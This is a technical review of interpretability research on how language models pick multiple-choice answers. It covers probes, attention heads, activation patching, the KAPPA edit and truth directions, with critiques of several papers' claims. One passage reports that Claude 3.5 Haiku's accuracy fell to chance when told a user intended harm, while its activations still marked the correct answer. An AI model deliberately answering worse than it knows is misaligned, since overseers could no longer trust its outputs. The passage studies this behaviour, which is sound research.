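1. Train the four-way probe on ordinary prompts.
2. Reassign the letters at random but keep the option texts in order, for example "(C) basalt, (A) iron, (D) magma, (B) quartz".
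3. Run the model on the new prompts and apply the old probe without retraining it.
4. Compare the probe's output with the position of the winning option, and then with the letter that now belongs to it.

If the model chooses iron, which is in second position but has the letter A, a probe that reads positions will output "B", the letter it learned for that position, while one that reads letters will output "A". A random shuffle leaves the chosen option's letter unchanged a quarter of the time, so a probe that reads only positions would match the letter on about 25% of prompts.

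At the line break after the last option, the probe's output matched the winner's position well in the middle layers, but it didn't match the letter in any layer. At the answer tokens, the probe's output in the late layers matched the letter almost perfectly and the position poorly. So information about which option won appears in the activations soon after the last option, while information about which letter to print appears only near the output. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first selects an option and then binds it to a letter.

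### Whether the model uses these signals

To test whether the model relies on what these probes read, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces some of the activations on one prompt with those from another. Their two prompts have different correct letters. They measured how far the patch moves the logit $\ell$ of the first prompt's letter back to its original value:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}{\ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}.$$

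A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the logit completely.

Suppose the first prompt lists "(A) white, (B) grey", the second lists "(A) grey, (B) white", and white is correct. The researchers changed only the part of the activations that the per-option probe reads, so that each option in the second prompt got the score of the option with the same letter in the first. Faithfulness was 0.75 in Llama and 0.38 in Qwen. When the two prompts differed in their letters instead of the order of their texts, it was 0.87 and 0.45. Matching options by text instead of by letter had almost no effect in three of four cases and a negative effect (−0.28) in the fourth.

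Wong and colleagues infer that the per-option score is linked to the letter, but there is a simpler explanation. White is correct in both prompts, so its score is high in both, and copying that score between prompts changes little. Matching options by letter instead gives grey a high score, and the model then tends to choose grey. If this explanation is right, the experiment is good evidence that the model's choice depends on the per-option scores, but it doesn't show that those scores are linked to letters.

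Patching what the four-way probe reads had a negligible effect at the line break after the last option, and a large one only at the final "(". The negligible effect was bound to happen when the letters were swapped, because the winner's position stays the same and a patch of the position has nothing to correct. But swapping the texts does move the winner, and the effect was still negligible. So although the winner is readable after the last option, the model doesn't seem to take its answer from there. It may instead attend from the end of the prompt to each option's line break, as the select-and-copy heads of Tulchinskii and colleagues do. Later steps therefore don't necessarily depend on a choice that is readable early. Both models are also fairly small, and the researchers used only one prompt format.

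### Heads that select an option and heads that fetch its letter

Earlier work on attention heads had suggested such a division. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied Chinchilla, now an old model. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% on MMLU when they compared the probabilities of the letters and 32% when they compared those of the option texts. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% and 65%. The smaller model also did no better than chance when it only had to say which option repeated a given word, so it had some knowledge that it couldn't turn into letters.

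In the larger model, Lieberum and colleagues found correct-letter heads, which attend from the last token to the letter in front of the right option and raise that letter's probability. Each letter comes before its option's text, so the information about which option is right must come from somewhere else. They traced much of it to other heads, called content gatherers, which attend from the last token to the end of the right option's text. The most important of these, head 18 in layer 24, has little direct effect on the output but strongly affects where the correct-letter heads attend. This fits the two-stage account, in which one group of heads selects the option and a later group retrieves its letter.

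The correct-letter heads seem to find the letter partly by its place in the list. Three dimensions of their queries and keys are enough to preserve their effect on ordinary questions, and in these dimensions the keys of the four letters form the corners of a tetrahedron. With random capital letters instead of A to D, the same three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so they also encode something specific to the usual letters. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of how models retrieve items paired in a text, likewise finds that position is only one of several signals at the last token, and that others depend on the associated word or point directly to the item.

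In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) located the two steps at different layers of the last token. They patched its residual stream between prompts that had the correct answer in different positions. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, the patch changed the answer decisively at layer 24, because of a single attention head there. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the answer changed only at layer 29. Before that layer, the model gave some probability to A, B, C and D, although none of them was a label in the prompt. A patch that changed the labels from letters to numbers but kept the answer's position also took effect at layer 29. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the answer and layer 29 its symbol. Qwen 2.5 1.5B also gave probability to A, B, C and D first, then switched to the prompt's labels at layer 23.

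The blog post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tests prompts that place the question after the options. The model hasn't processed the question when it reaches the line breaks in the options, so they can't contain a judgement of which option is correct. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct still answered 91.8% of ARC-Easy questions correctly, compared with 98.6% in the usual order, and the heads that contributed most directly to the answer were nearly the same. The post concludes that scores at the options can't be the main mechanism. That may go too far. The heads with a direct effect on the output include those that produce the letter, which both orders require, so they could be similar even if the model selects the option differently. But the model can evidently choose without such scores, and a method that reads them would fail on these prompts.

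### Persuasion acts on the selection

The decision heads that Sun and colleagues found in their study of persuasion belong to the selection step. Like the content gatherers, they attend mainly to the end of an option rather than to its letter. The study used 489 factual questions, each with nine persuasive passages. When a model had answered a question correctly, adding a passage led it to a wrong answer in 34% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

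In Llama 3, setting the main decision head's output to the value it has without the passage raised the correct answer's probability by 47 points on average, and doing the same to only the head's attention weights raised it by 42. One direction in the activations at the options' line breaks largely determines where the head attends. Adding that direction to an option's key makes the model choose that option more often. Heads in earlier layers attend to important words in the passage and change the options' values along this direction.

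The same heads also respond to good evidence. Sun and colleagues took questions that were impossible to answer from a short context and added the missing information. Copying the Llama head's output from the informative prompt into the ambiguous one raised the probability of the supported answer by 41 points. The decision head therefore passes on the option the context favours, whether the context is reliable or misleading.

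A model can also select the wrong option even when its activations mark the right one. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. After they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. A direction in the activations that normally marks the correct answer still marked it in about 93% of cases, but the heads that select the answer often attended to the wrong option. Suppressing one feature associated with refusals raised accuracy to 93%.

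### Which errors a reading can repair

If the model selects iron, option B, but prints C, the right option is still readable at the options' line breaks and possibly in the middle layers of the last token. A method that reads either place could correct the answer. Even a probe trained on the model's own choices could help if it reads the option's position and not its letter. Wong and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen.

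If the activations at the options favour iron but the model's heads select magma, as in the Claude experiment, the correct answer has to be read from those activations. A probe that predicts the model's choice would repeat the error, and so would the query-key score. If the activations at the options also favour magma, for example because the model has learned a misconception, reading them gives the same wrong answer.

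Persuasion is harder to classify because the passage changes the values at the options that guide the decision heads. But some information that could correct the answer remains. Sun and colleagues trained probes that largely separated correct options from the ones the passages argued for. A small trained correction to the decision heads' keys then raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points and preserved more than 95% of the answers that were correct without a passage. Both the probes and the correction were trained on examples of persuasion, so they may detect that a passage promotes an option rather than that the option is false.

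Errors in attaching the letter are probably not the main problem for models that handle the format well. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that many models got all or nearly all of a similar set of colour questions right but did much worse on HellaSwag and MMLU. The ability to handle the format can appear abruptly in training. The base version of Olmo 7B went from near chance to near 100% on the colour questions between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Even a model that does well on the colour questions can have only small differences between the letters' logits on harder questions, so a slight preference for one letter could still change its answer.

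## Comparing a probe for the correct answer with a probe for the model's answer

Wong and colleagues' probes predict which option a model will choose. Park and colleagues trained one probe to predict the model's choice and another, on the same activations, to predict the correct option. The probe for the correct option was about 20 points more accurate than the model's own answers on TruthfulQA, but barely more accurate on most tests of factual knowledge.

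### Two probes on one activation

Both probes read the residual stream $h$ at the last token of a letter prompt and give each of the $k$ options a score:

$$s_{\text{know}} = W_{\text{know}}^\top h + b_{\text{know}}, \qquad s_{\text{pred}} = W_{\text{pred}}^\top h + b_{\text{pred}}.$$

The probe for the correct answer is called the knowledge probe, and the probe for the model's answer is called the prediction probe. They differ only in their training labels, which match on every question the model answers correctly.

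A preference for certain letters could create a gap between the knowledge probe and the model, so Park and colleagues tried to limit that preference. They compared 32 prompt formats and kept the one that spread answers most evenly over the options. They also ran every question with its options in several orders. Judging by the dataset sizes, they used eight orders for questions with four options and six for those with three, so the 2,208 test inputs for TruthfulQA come from only 276 questions. They chose the layer with the most accurate knowledge probe among those where the prediction probe matched the model's choice on more than 85% of validation inputs.

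They measure the knowledge-prediction gap in two ways besides accuracy, both of which compare the knowledge probe with the model's actual output. The agreement rate is the share of questions on which the two pick the same option. The other measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's distribution over the options, $p_M$, and the probe's, $p_K$:

$$\text{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_K) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_M(i) \log \frac{p_M(i)}{p_K(i)}.$$

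The divergence is zero when the model and the probe give identical distributions. Suppose the model gives A to D the probabilities 0.05, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.10, and the probe gives them 0.10, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. They pick different options, and the divergence is 0.41. If the model instead gives B 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, while the probe gives B 0.55 and the others 0.15 each, both pick B, but the divergence is higher, at 0.47, because the probe is less confident than the model. Similarly, in the real data for Qwen 2.5 7B on ARC's Challenge part, the agreement rate is 98.5% but the divergence is still 0.55. The agreement rate is therefore easier to interpret than the divergence.

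### Results by type of task

The table gives the model's accuracy in percent, the knowledge probe's gain over it in percentage points, and the agreement rate in percent. BBH is a collection of difficult puzzles. Its algorithmic part includes logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, and its language part includes understanding dates and recommending films. PubMedQA asks about biomedical research, and BBQ tests for social bias. ARC, PubMedQA and BBQ have three options here, and the other datasets have four.

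| Type | Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Gain | Agreement | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gain | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GSM8K | 32.6 | +4.1 | 53.7 | 47.8 | +2.5 | 60.3 |
| | BBH, algorithmic | 45.1 | +5.5 | 62.1 | 51.0 | +4.4 | 69.6 |
| | BBH, language | 59.6 | +3.9 | 73.9 | 61.1 | +5.1 | 69.8 |
| Knowledge | MMLU Humanities | 58.6 | +3.4 | 77.9 | 59.9 | +2.6 | 78.5 |
| | MMLU Social Sciences | 74.0 | −0.6 | 90.5 | 78.8 | +0.2 | 95.9 |
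| | MMLU STEM | 54.7 | +0.2 | 91.1 | 65.2 | +0.2 | 89.7 |
| | ARC Challenge | 85.0 | +0.2 | 98.0 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 98.5 |
| | PubMedQA | 75.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 72.3 | −0.3 | 89.8 |
| Truthfulness and bias | TruthfulQA | 56.7 | +19.6 | 62.1 | 58.8 | +21.3 | 61.8 |
| | BBQ, age | 59.9 | +29.3 | 59.2 | 83.2 | +9.3 | 84.0 |
| | BBQ, religion | 67.6 | +10.6 | 79.1 | 79.6 | +0.7 | 98.5 |

The gains on knowledge questions are small even though there are many errors to correct. Llama gets 45% of the MMLU STEM questions wrong, but the knowledge probe picks Llama's answer 91% of the time. Training the probe with labels for the correct answers found little in the activations that predicted them better than Llama's choice did. MMLU Humanities is a partial exception, perhaps because it includes formal logic and moral scenarios as well as history.

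A probe can often disagree with the model and still be only slightly more accurate. On GSM8K, the probe and Llama disagree on 46% of inputs, but the probe is only 4 points more accurate. In the remaining disagreements, both are wrong or the probe's corrections and new errors cancel out. On TruthfulQA, they disagree on 38% of inputs, and the probe is almost 20 points more accurate, so it corrects the model on 20% to 29% of inputs and introduces an error on at most 9%.

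On GSM8K, the probe is only slightly more accurate than the model's immediate answers, which leaves little room for the improvement Park and colleagues hope for. They suggest that models trained to write out intermediate steps may not make full use of their activations when they have to answer at once, and hope that closing this gap could reduce the computation needed for reasoning. Qwen 2.5 7B is right 47.8% of the time when it picks a letter immediately and 91.6% when it writes its own answer without options. The probe reaches 50.3%, so most of what the model needs to solve these problems is not linearly readable before it starts writing.

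### Whether the probe learned to answer "undetermined"

For truthfulness and bias, their explanation is that models tend to choose a definite answer even when they should abstain. BBQ is a good test of this because each question concerns two people or groups and has a third option that is some version of "undetermined". For example, a text might mention that a 22-year-old and a 78-year-old both booked a taxi, followed by a question about which of them struggled with the app. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so "undetermined" is correct. The clear version adds the missing information.

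*BiasFreeBench* (2025) counts 1,840 ambiguous questions on age and 600 on religion. Park and colleagues' dataset sizes correspond to twice those numbers, so "undetermined" should be correct for half of the questions. They report that the model chose it in 13% to 27% of cases and the probe in 38% to 51%. They attribute these figures to Qwen, but the accuracies they list alongside match Llama's on TruthfulQA and the age questions. If the higher figures are for the age questions, Llama chose "undetermined" at least 23 percentage points less often than it should have, which would account for more than half of its errors on those questions.

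The probe may have learned from its labels that "undetermined" is often right. That alone wouldn't explain its accuracy of about 89%, since always choosing "undetermined" would score 50%. Even if the probe answered every ambiguous question correctly, it must also have answered about 78% of the clear ones correctly.

Much of a probe's gain on BBQ could come from learning when the benchmark expects a model to abstain, because the model's output already handles clear questions well. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on clear and ambiguous versions of BBQ questions about gender, nationality and religion. The model was right on 91.2% of the clear questions but only 54.5% of the ambiguous ones. A probe that matched the model on clear questions and always chose "undetermined" on ambiguous ones would score about 96%.

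A prompt can produce part of the same change. When Lin and colleagues asked the model to be fair, accuracy rose to 75.1% on ambiguous questions and fell to 86.1% on clear ones. Average accuracy rose by about 8 points, and the method required no labels or access to activations.

Qwen's result on religion fits this explanation less well. The model got a fifth of the questions wrong, but the probe gained only 0.7 points and almost always repeated the model's answer. If the rule about abstaining were easy to learn, this probe should have learned it too. The amount of training data can't fully explain the small gain, because Llama's probe gained 10.6 points with the same number of training questions.

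### A misplaced threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) ask how much of such a gap requires access to activations. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe, tested on types of argument it hadn't seen in training, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

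The difference between the logits of "YES" and "NO" had an AUROC of 0.887, so it ranked the conclusions fairly well. But every difference was above zero, the threshold at which the answer changes, so the model gave the same answer every time. Moving the threshold to a single value estimated on other types of argument raised accuracy to 81.0%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt instead raised it to 81.9%. The probe scored 89.8%.

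The probe's advantage in AUROC over the logit difference shrank as models got larger, from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits.

This may apply to BBQ, where a model could give "undetermined" too low a logit by a roughly constant amount. The natural test is to add a constant to the logit of whichever letter stands for "undetermined" and compare the result with the probe. On TruthfulQA, the options don't share such roles, so a single threshold is a less obvious explanation for the 20 points. (The probe may benefit from differences in wording between true and false answers there.)

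Changing the threshold also can't help when a model links answers to the wrong letters. When Qwen3-4B had to answer "B" for valid conclusions and "A" for invalid ones, its logit difference had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt, so it almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones.

### The angle between the probes

Park and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of the gap. They treat each probe's weight vectors as directions in the residual stream. Adding the same vector to all of a probe's weight vectors changes every option's score by the same amount, so only the differences between the weight vectors affect the choice. They therefore subtract the probe's average weight vector from each of its weight vectors. For four options, this leaves a subspace of at most three dimensions per probe.

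Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, then

$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(Q_A^\top Q_B),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. An average angle of 0° means that the subspaces are identical, and 90° that they are perpendicular.

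On TruthfulQA, GSM8K and the algorithmic part of BBH, the average angle between the knowledge and prediction subspaces is roughly 60° to 80° in early and middle layers. It rises to nearly 90° in the late layers, where the researchers make their edits. The average angle between random subspaces of the same size is 88.7°. Park and colleagues conclude that the model represents the correct answer and its own choice along separate directions.

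Two probes with nearly perpendicular weights can still read the same information. Suppose two numbers in the activations always have the same value. A probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have perpendicular weights but identical scores. Activations contain many correlations like this. In their conference slides, Park and colleagues compare the two probes' scores for the first option and find a correlation of 0.61 to 0.68 on datasets with a large gap and 0.97 to 0.99 on datasets with a small one. The correlation between scores is more informative than the angle between weights. A useful control for the angle would be the angle between two knowledge probes trained on different halves of the questions.

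Across eight datasets, the rank correlation between the average angle separating the two probes' weights and how often the probes disagree is 0.976 for Llama (p = 0.001) and 0.619 for Qwen (p = 0.106). The training labels may produce part of this relationship. On a dataset where the model is usually right, both probes train on nearly the same labels, so they should have more similar weights and agree more often.

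### Moving the model's answer towards the probe's

If the prediction subspace controls the answer, changing the activations within it should change what the model chooses. Park and colleagues test this with an edit called KAPPA. It looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to $h$ that makes the prediction probe's scores equal the knowledge probe's:

$$W_{\text{pred}}^\top (h+\delta) + b_{\text{pred}} = s_{\text{know}}.$$

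Subtracting the current prediction scores from both sides leaves

$$W_{\text{pred}}^\top \delta = s_{\text{know}} - s_{\text{pred}}.$$

Any part of $\delta$ that is perpendicular to all the prediction probe's weight vectors has no effect on the left side and only makes the change longer. The smallest $\delta$ must therefore be a combination of those weight vectors, $\delta = W_{\text{pred}}\, z$. Substituting this gives

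$$W_{\text{pred}}^\top W_{\text{pred}}\, z = s_{\text{know}} - s_{\text{pred}}.$$

If the weight vectors are linearly independent, the matrix on the left has an inverse, and solving for $z$ yields the edit:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{pred}}\left(W_{\text{pred}}^\top W_{\text{pred}}\right)^{-1}\left(s_{\text{know}} - s_{\text{pred}}\right).$$

In an example with two options, iron and magma, the prediction probe's weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 2, so $W_{\text{pred}}^\top W_{\text{pred}}$ is 4 times the identity matrix. The prediction scores are 1 for iron and 3 for magma, and the knowledge scores are 3 for iron and 1 for magma. The edit adds $2/4 = 0.5$ times iron's weight vector and subtracts 0.5 times magma's. Iron's prediction score rises by $0.5 \times 4 = 2$, to 3, and magma's falls to 1. The size and direction of this edit depend on the question, whereas Li and colleagues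 add a fixed vector to each head.

In the experiments, KAPPA pushes the model strongly towards the option the probe scores highest, rather than making this minimal edit. Park and colleagues first multiply the knowledge scores by 30 when editing one layer, or by 10 when editing three or six. Raising the factor from 30 to 80 further improved TruthfulQA accuracy in all six models they tested.

The next table compares the percentage accuracy of the edited model and the knowledge probe. For each dataset, it shows the best of the one-, three- and six-layer edits, which slightly favours editing.

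| Dataset | Llama, unedited | Llama, edited | Llama, probe | Qwen, unedited | Qwen, edited | Qwen, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 47.8 | 49.6 | 50.3 |
| BBH, algorithmic | 45.1 | 50.1 | 50.7 | 51.0 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| BBH, language | 59.6 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 61.1 | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| BBQ, age | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 92.5 |
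| BBQ, religion | 67.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 80.3 |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, reading the probe directly is more accurate than editing the activations. Editing ties in one and leads by 0.2 points in the other. There is little reason to edit the activations just to choose an option, since KAPPA has to compute the knowledge probe's scores anyway.

The results are mixed on whether the prediction subspace controls the answer. On TruthfulQA, editing one layer raised the agreement rate from 62.1% to 78.8% in Llama, but only from 61.8% to 64.0% in Qwen. Editing six layers raised Qwen's rate only to 67.3%. If the scores in this subspace fully determined the answer, such a strong edit should have brought agreement close to 100%. The edit changes the activations at the last token but not at the options, so later attention heads may still retrieve the original choice from the options'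 activations.

### Larger models

On TruthfulQA, the gap narrows as models get larger, but it doesn't disappear:

| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 40.7 | 69.5 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5 | 78.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6 | 85.8 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.5 | 89.1 | 9.6 |

From Qwen3 4B to 32B, the model's own accuracy rises by 23 points and the probe's by about 10. Park and colleagues suggest that smaller models, which are often trained on the outputs of larger ones, may acquire much of the larger models' knowledge without the ability to use it reliably. They add that this can't be the only cause, since the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's own is also large in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they class as not trained this way.

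The gap narrows less as a share of each model's errors. It equals 51% of the errors for Qwen3 4B, 50% for the 14B model and 47% for the 32B model, so the probe would remove about half of the errors at every size on this dataset. These models are all small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in the strongest models.

There was no such benefit on GSM8K. With Qwen3 4B, the probe scored 46.7% and the model 47.1%. With Qwen3 14B, the probe scored 56.6% and the model 63.5%, so the model was using information that the linear probe couldn't extract. Editing one layer of the 14B model raised its agreement with the probe from 63.5% to 73.8% but lowered its accuracy to 53.0%. The knowledge-prediction gap had shrunk as measured by the agreement rate, but more agreement is an improvement only where the probe is more accurate than the model.

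### Other datasets and free text

Park and colleagues also trained both probes on one dataset and used them to edit Llama's activations on another. Transfer was limited and worked best between similar tasks. Probes trained on TruthfulQA raised agreement on BBQ's age questions by 5.7 points, compared with 15 to 22 points for probes trained on the age questions. Probes trained on the language part of BBH raised agreement on GSM8K by 4.8 points.

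Similarity between individual tasks matters more than whether they come from the same collection. When probes from GSM8K or the algorithmic part of BBH guided the edit on the language part of BBH, puzzles about dates and about penguins in a table had more corrected answers and fewer new errors. Film recommendations and a task about humorous names had fewer corrections and more new errors. Transfer to the algorithmic part mostly failed, with few corrections and many new errors, especially on questions about the order of events.

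In a free-text test, Qwen 2.5 7B answered without seeing the options, the edit was applied at every new token, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The probes still came from prompts answered with a letter. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 41.7% to 44.2%, which is about 7 of the 276 questions and could easily be chance. It rose from 89.7% to 89.9% on BBQ's age questions and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K.

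On the age questions, Qwen's accuracy without the edit is more informative than the edit's effect. Qwen was right 89.7% of the time when it answered without options and 83.2% when it had to pick a letter. The probe was right 92.5% of the time. Qwen's two accuracies aren't strictly comparable, because a judge model scored the free-text answers. Still, they suggest that much of the gap between Qwen's letter choices and the probe comes from the multiple-choice format.

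## Scoring options along the average difference between correct and incorrect answers

Park and colleagues trained a probe with a separate output for each option. If each option goes into a separate input instead, a single vector can score them all without training. Armstrong and colleagues subtract the average activation of wrong answers from that of correct answers, then choose the option whose activation lies furthest along the resulting direction. With 50 labelled questions, this beat length-normalised log-probability by 10 to 32 points on ARC-Challenge and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. A direction from ARC helped much less on TruthfulQA than one from TruthfulQA itself, and the researchers conclude that models represent several separate kinds of correctness.

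### Two averages and a dot product

For each labelled question $Q_i$, they run the model on the question followed by each option. They take the residual stream at the last token in one layer and divide it by its length, which gives a vector $\tilde h$ of length 1. They then subtract the average vector of the question's $K$ wrong answers from the vector of its correct answer $A_i^+$:

$$d_i = \tilde h(Q_i, A_i^+) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde h(Q_i, w_{ik}).$$

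The direction $\hat\delta$ is the average of these differences over the 50 questions, scaled to length 1. The method scores each new option $A$ as $\hat\delta \cdot \tilde h(Q, A)$ and chooses the option with the highest score.

In a two-dimensional example with two labelled questions and one wrong answer each, let the correct answers have the vectors (0.96, 0.28) and (0.80, 0.60), and the wrong ones (0.60, 0.80) and (0.28, 0.96). The differences are (0.36, −0.52) and (0.52, −0.36). Their average is (0.44, −0.44), which becomes (0.71, −0.71) at length 1. The third column of this table scores the options for the main material of Earth's core with that direction:

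| Option | Activation | Correct minus wrong | Correct minus no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| basalt | (0.28, 0.96) | −0.48 | 0.92 |
| iron | (0.80, 0.60) | **0.14** | 0.97 |
| magma | (0.60, 0.80) | −0.14 | **1.00** |
| quartz | (0.00, 1.00) | −0.71 | 0.77 |

Armstrong and colleagues found that the best layer on ARC was between 56% and 70% of the way through each of the five models. This range is uncertain. The smallest model did best at the shallowest depth they tried, so its real peak could be earlier. They also list layer 22 of 32 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) gives layer 28 as this model's last, which would put layer 22 at 79%. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the best layers at 46% to 75% of the depth in eight models with at least 1 billion parameters.

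### Why the wrong answers matter

Armstrong and colleagues also tried subtracting the activation for the question with an empty answer. This can fail, as the last column of the table shows. If the empty answer has the vector (−0.28, −0.96), the direction from it to the correct answers is (0.64, 0.77). All four options then score at least 0.77 because all of them are answers, and magma scores slightly higher than iron.

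The direction from no answer to a correct answer contains everything that changes when some text follows "Answer:". Much of that change is the same for wrong answers. The contrast with wrong answers removes it, as one can see by adding and subtracting the vector for the empty answer, $\tilde h_\varnothing$:

$$\tilde h_{\text{correct}} - \tilde h_{\text{wrong}} = (\tilde h_{\text{correct}} - \tilde h_\varnothing) - (\tilde h_{\text{wrong}} - \tilde h_\varnothing).$$

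On ARC, Gemma 2 2B scored 27.6% with the no-answer direction and 66.5% with the contrast. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 35.1% and 61.1%, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 26.1% and 44.7%. Gemma's and Llama's scores with the no-answer direction are about what guessing gets on four-option questions, although Armstrong and colleagues describe that direction as anti-correlated with correctness.

The one reported exception is layer 12 of Llama 3.2 1B, where the two directions nearly coincide and both seem to work. With the contrast direction, choosing the highest-scoring option was right on 53.2% of questions, and choosing the lowest-scoring option was right on 54.0%. These figures are probably an error, because the two choices are different options unless scores tie, so the percentages can't add up to more than 100. The main results for this model come from layer 9.

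*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) had already used the vector from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, under the name mass-mean probing.

### Averages and trained probes

A logistic regression probe trained on the same 50 questions came within 2.1 points of the averaging method for every model on both ARC and TruthfulQA. This shows only that one other linear method did no better with the same small sample, though Armstrong and colleagues take it to mean that the average captures all the usable information in the examples.

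Logistic regression and the difference in means can find different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* considers data in which another feature varies independently of truth, along a direction that isn't perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the interference from the other feature, while the difference in means stays on the truth direction because the other feature averages out. In the paper's tests, the two methods were about equally accurate as classifiers, but editing activations along the difference in means affected the model's output more.

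Cho and colleagues offer an explanation for why averages are enough. They classify an answer by whether its activation is closer to the average correct answer $\mu_+$ or the average wrong answer $\mu_-$. With squared distances, this is again a dot product with the difference in means:

$$\lVert h-\mu_-\rVert^2 - \lVert h-\mu_+\rVert^2 = 2\,h\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-) + \text{constant}.$$

Within a subspace of two to eight dimensions, also chosen with labels, this rule came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained probe. Methods that account for the shape of the correct and incorrect groups did no better, and representing each group by two or three averages instead of one gave slightly worse results. So the two groups seem to differ mostly in their averages.

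It is less clear that 50 questions are enough to locate the shift precisely. Armstrong and colleagues argue that they are, because the individual differences $d_i$ agree so well. They divide the length of the average difference by the standard deviation of the individual differences in a typical dimension, and get a ratio of 8 to 15. But the length adds up contributions from all $D$ dimensions, while the standard deviation is that of a single one. If $N$ differences had nothing in common, the ratio would still be about

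$$\sqrt{D/N}.$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 dimensions and 50 questions, the formula gives 9.1, and the measured ratio was 11.1. By this estimate, about two thirds of the vector's squared length is noise. The estimate is rough because in two smaller models, the ratio fell less than the formula predicts when the researchers used 100 questions.

The noise may do little harm on ARC, where Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 60.6% with both 50 and 100 questions, and Gemma 2 2B fell from 67.8% with 50 to 65.6% with 100. But in Cho and colleagues' experiments with the much older GPT-2, AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.69 with 25 labelled examples to 0.76 with 100.

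### Gains on ARC and TruthfulQA

The next table gives accuracy in percent. Each direction comes from 50 questions of the same dataset.

| Model | ARC, log-probability | ARC, direction | Gain | TruthfulQA, log-probability | TruthfulQA, direction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.0 | 44.7 | +9.7 | 33 | 76 | +43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41.0 | 61.1 | +20.1 | 31 | 73 | +41.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44.4 | 66.5 | +22.1 | 39 | 77 | +38.0 |
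| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.0 | 80.0 | +32.0 | 40 | 81 | +41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6 | 59.0 | +13.4 | 29 | 80 | +51.7 |

All ten gains exceed the roughly 8 points that Armstrong and colleagues give as the threshold for statistical significance. However, the ARC baseline is weak, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.0% with letter prompting on Park and colleagues' three-option version of ARC.

On ARC, accuracy rises with size within each family, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama does worse than the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. On TruthfulQA, a 1-billion-parameter model scores within about 5 points of the best result. If the direction measured how much a model knows about common misconceptions, the gap between these models would probably be larger. Part of the signal may instead be a pattern in the wording of TruthfulQA's answers, which would better explain the similar scores.

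*No One Size Fits All* (2026) reports four or five options per TruthfulQA question, so guessing would score 20% to 25%. All five models score above that by log-probability, but Armstrong and colleagues call these scores "near or below chance" and conclude that log-probability is misleading on TruthfulQA.

### Using the ARC direction elsewhere

Armstrong and colleagues also applied the direction they had fitted on ARC to other benchmarks without refitting it. The table shows the change in points relative to log-probability scoring.

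| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU physics | +5.3 | −4.6 | −4.0 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The ARC direction helps in nine of the twelve MMLU comparisons. The three losses are all under 5 points on 300 questions, so they could be chance. The direction produces gains on world history even though ARC contains only science questions.

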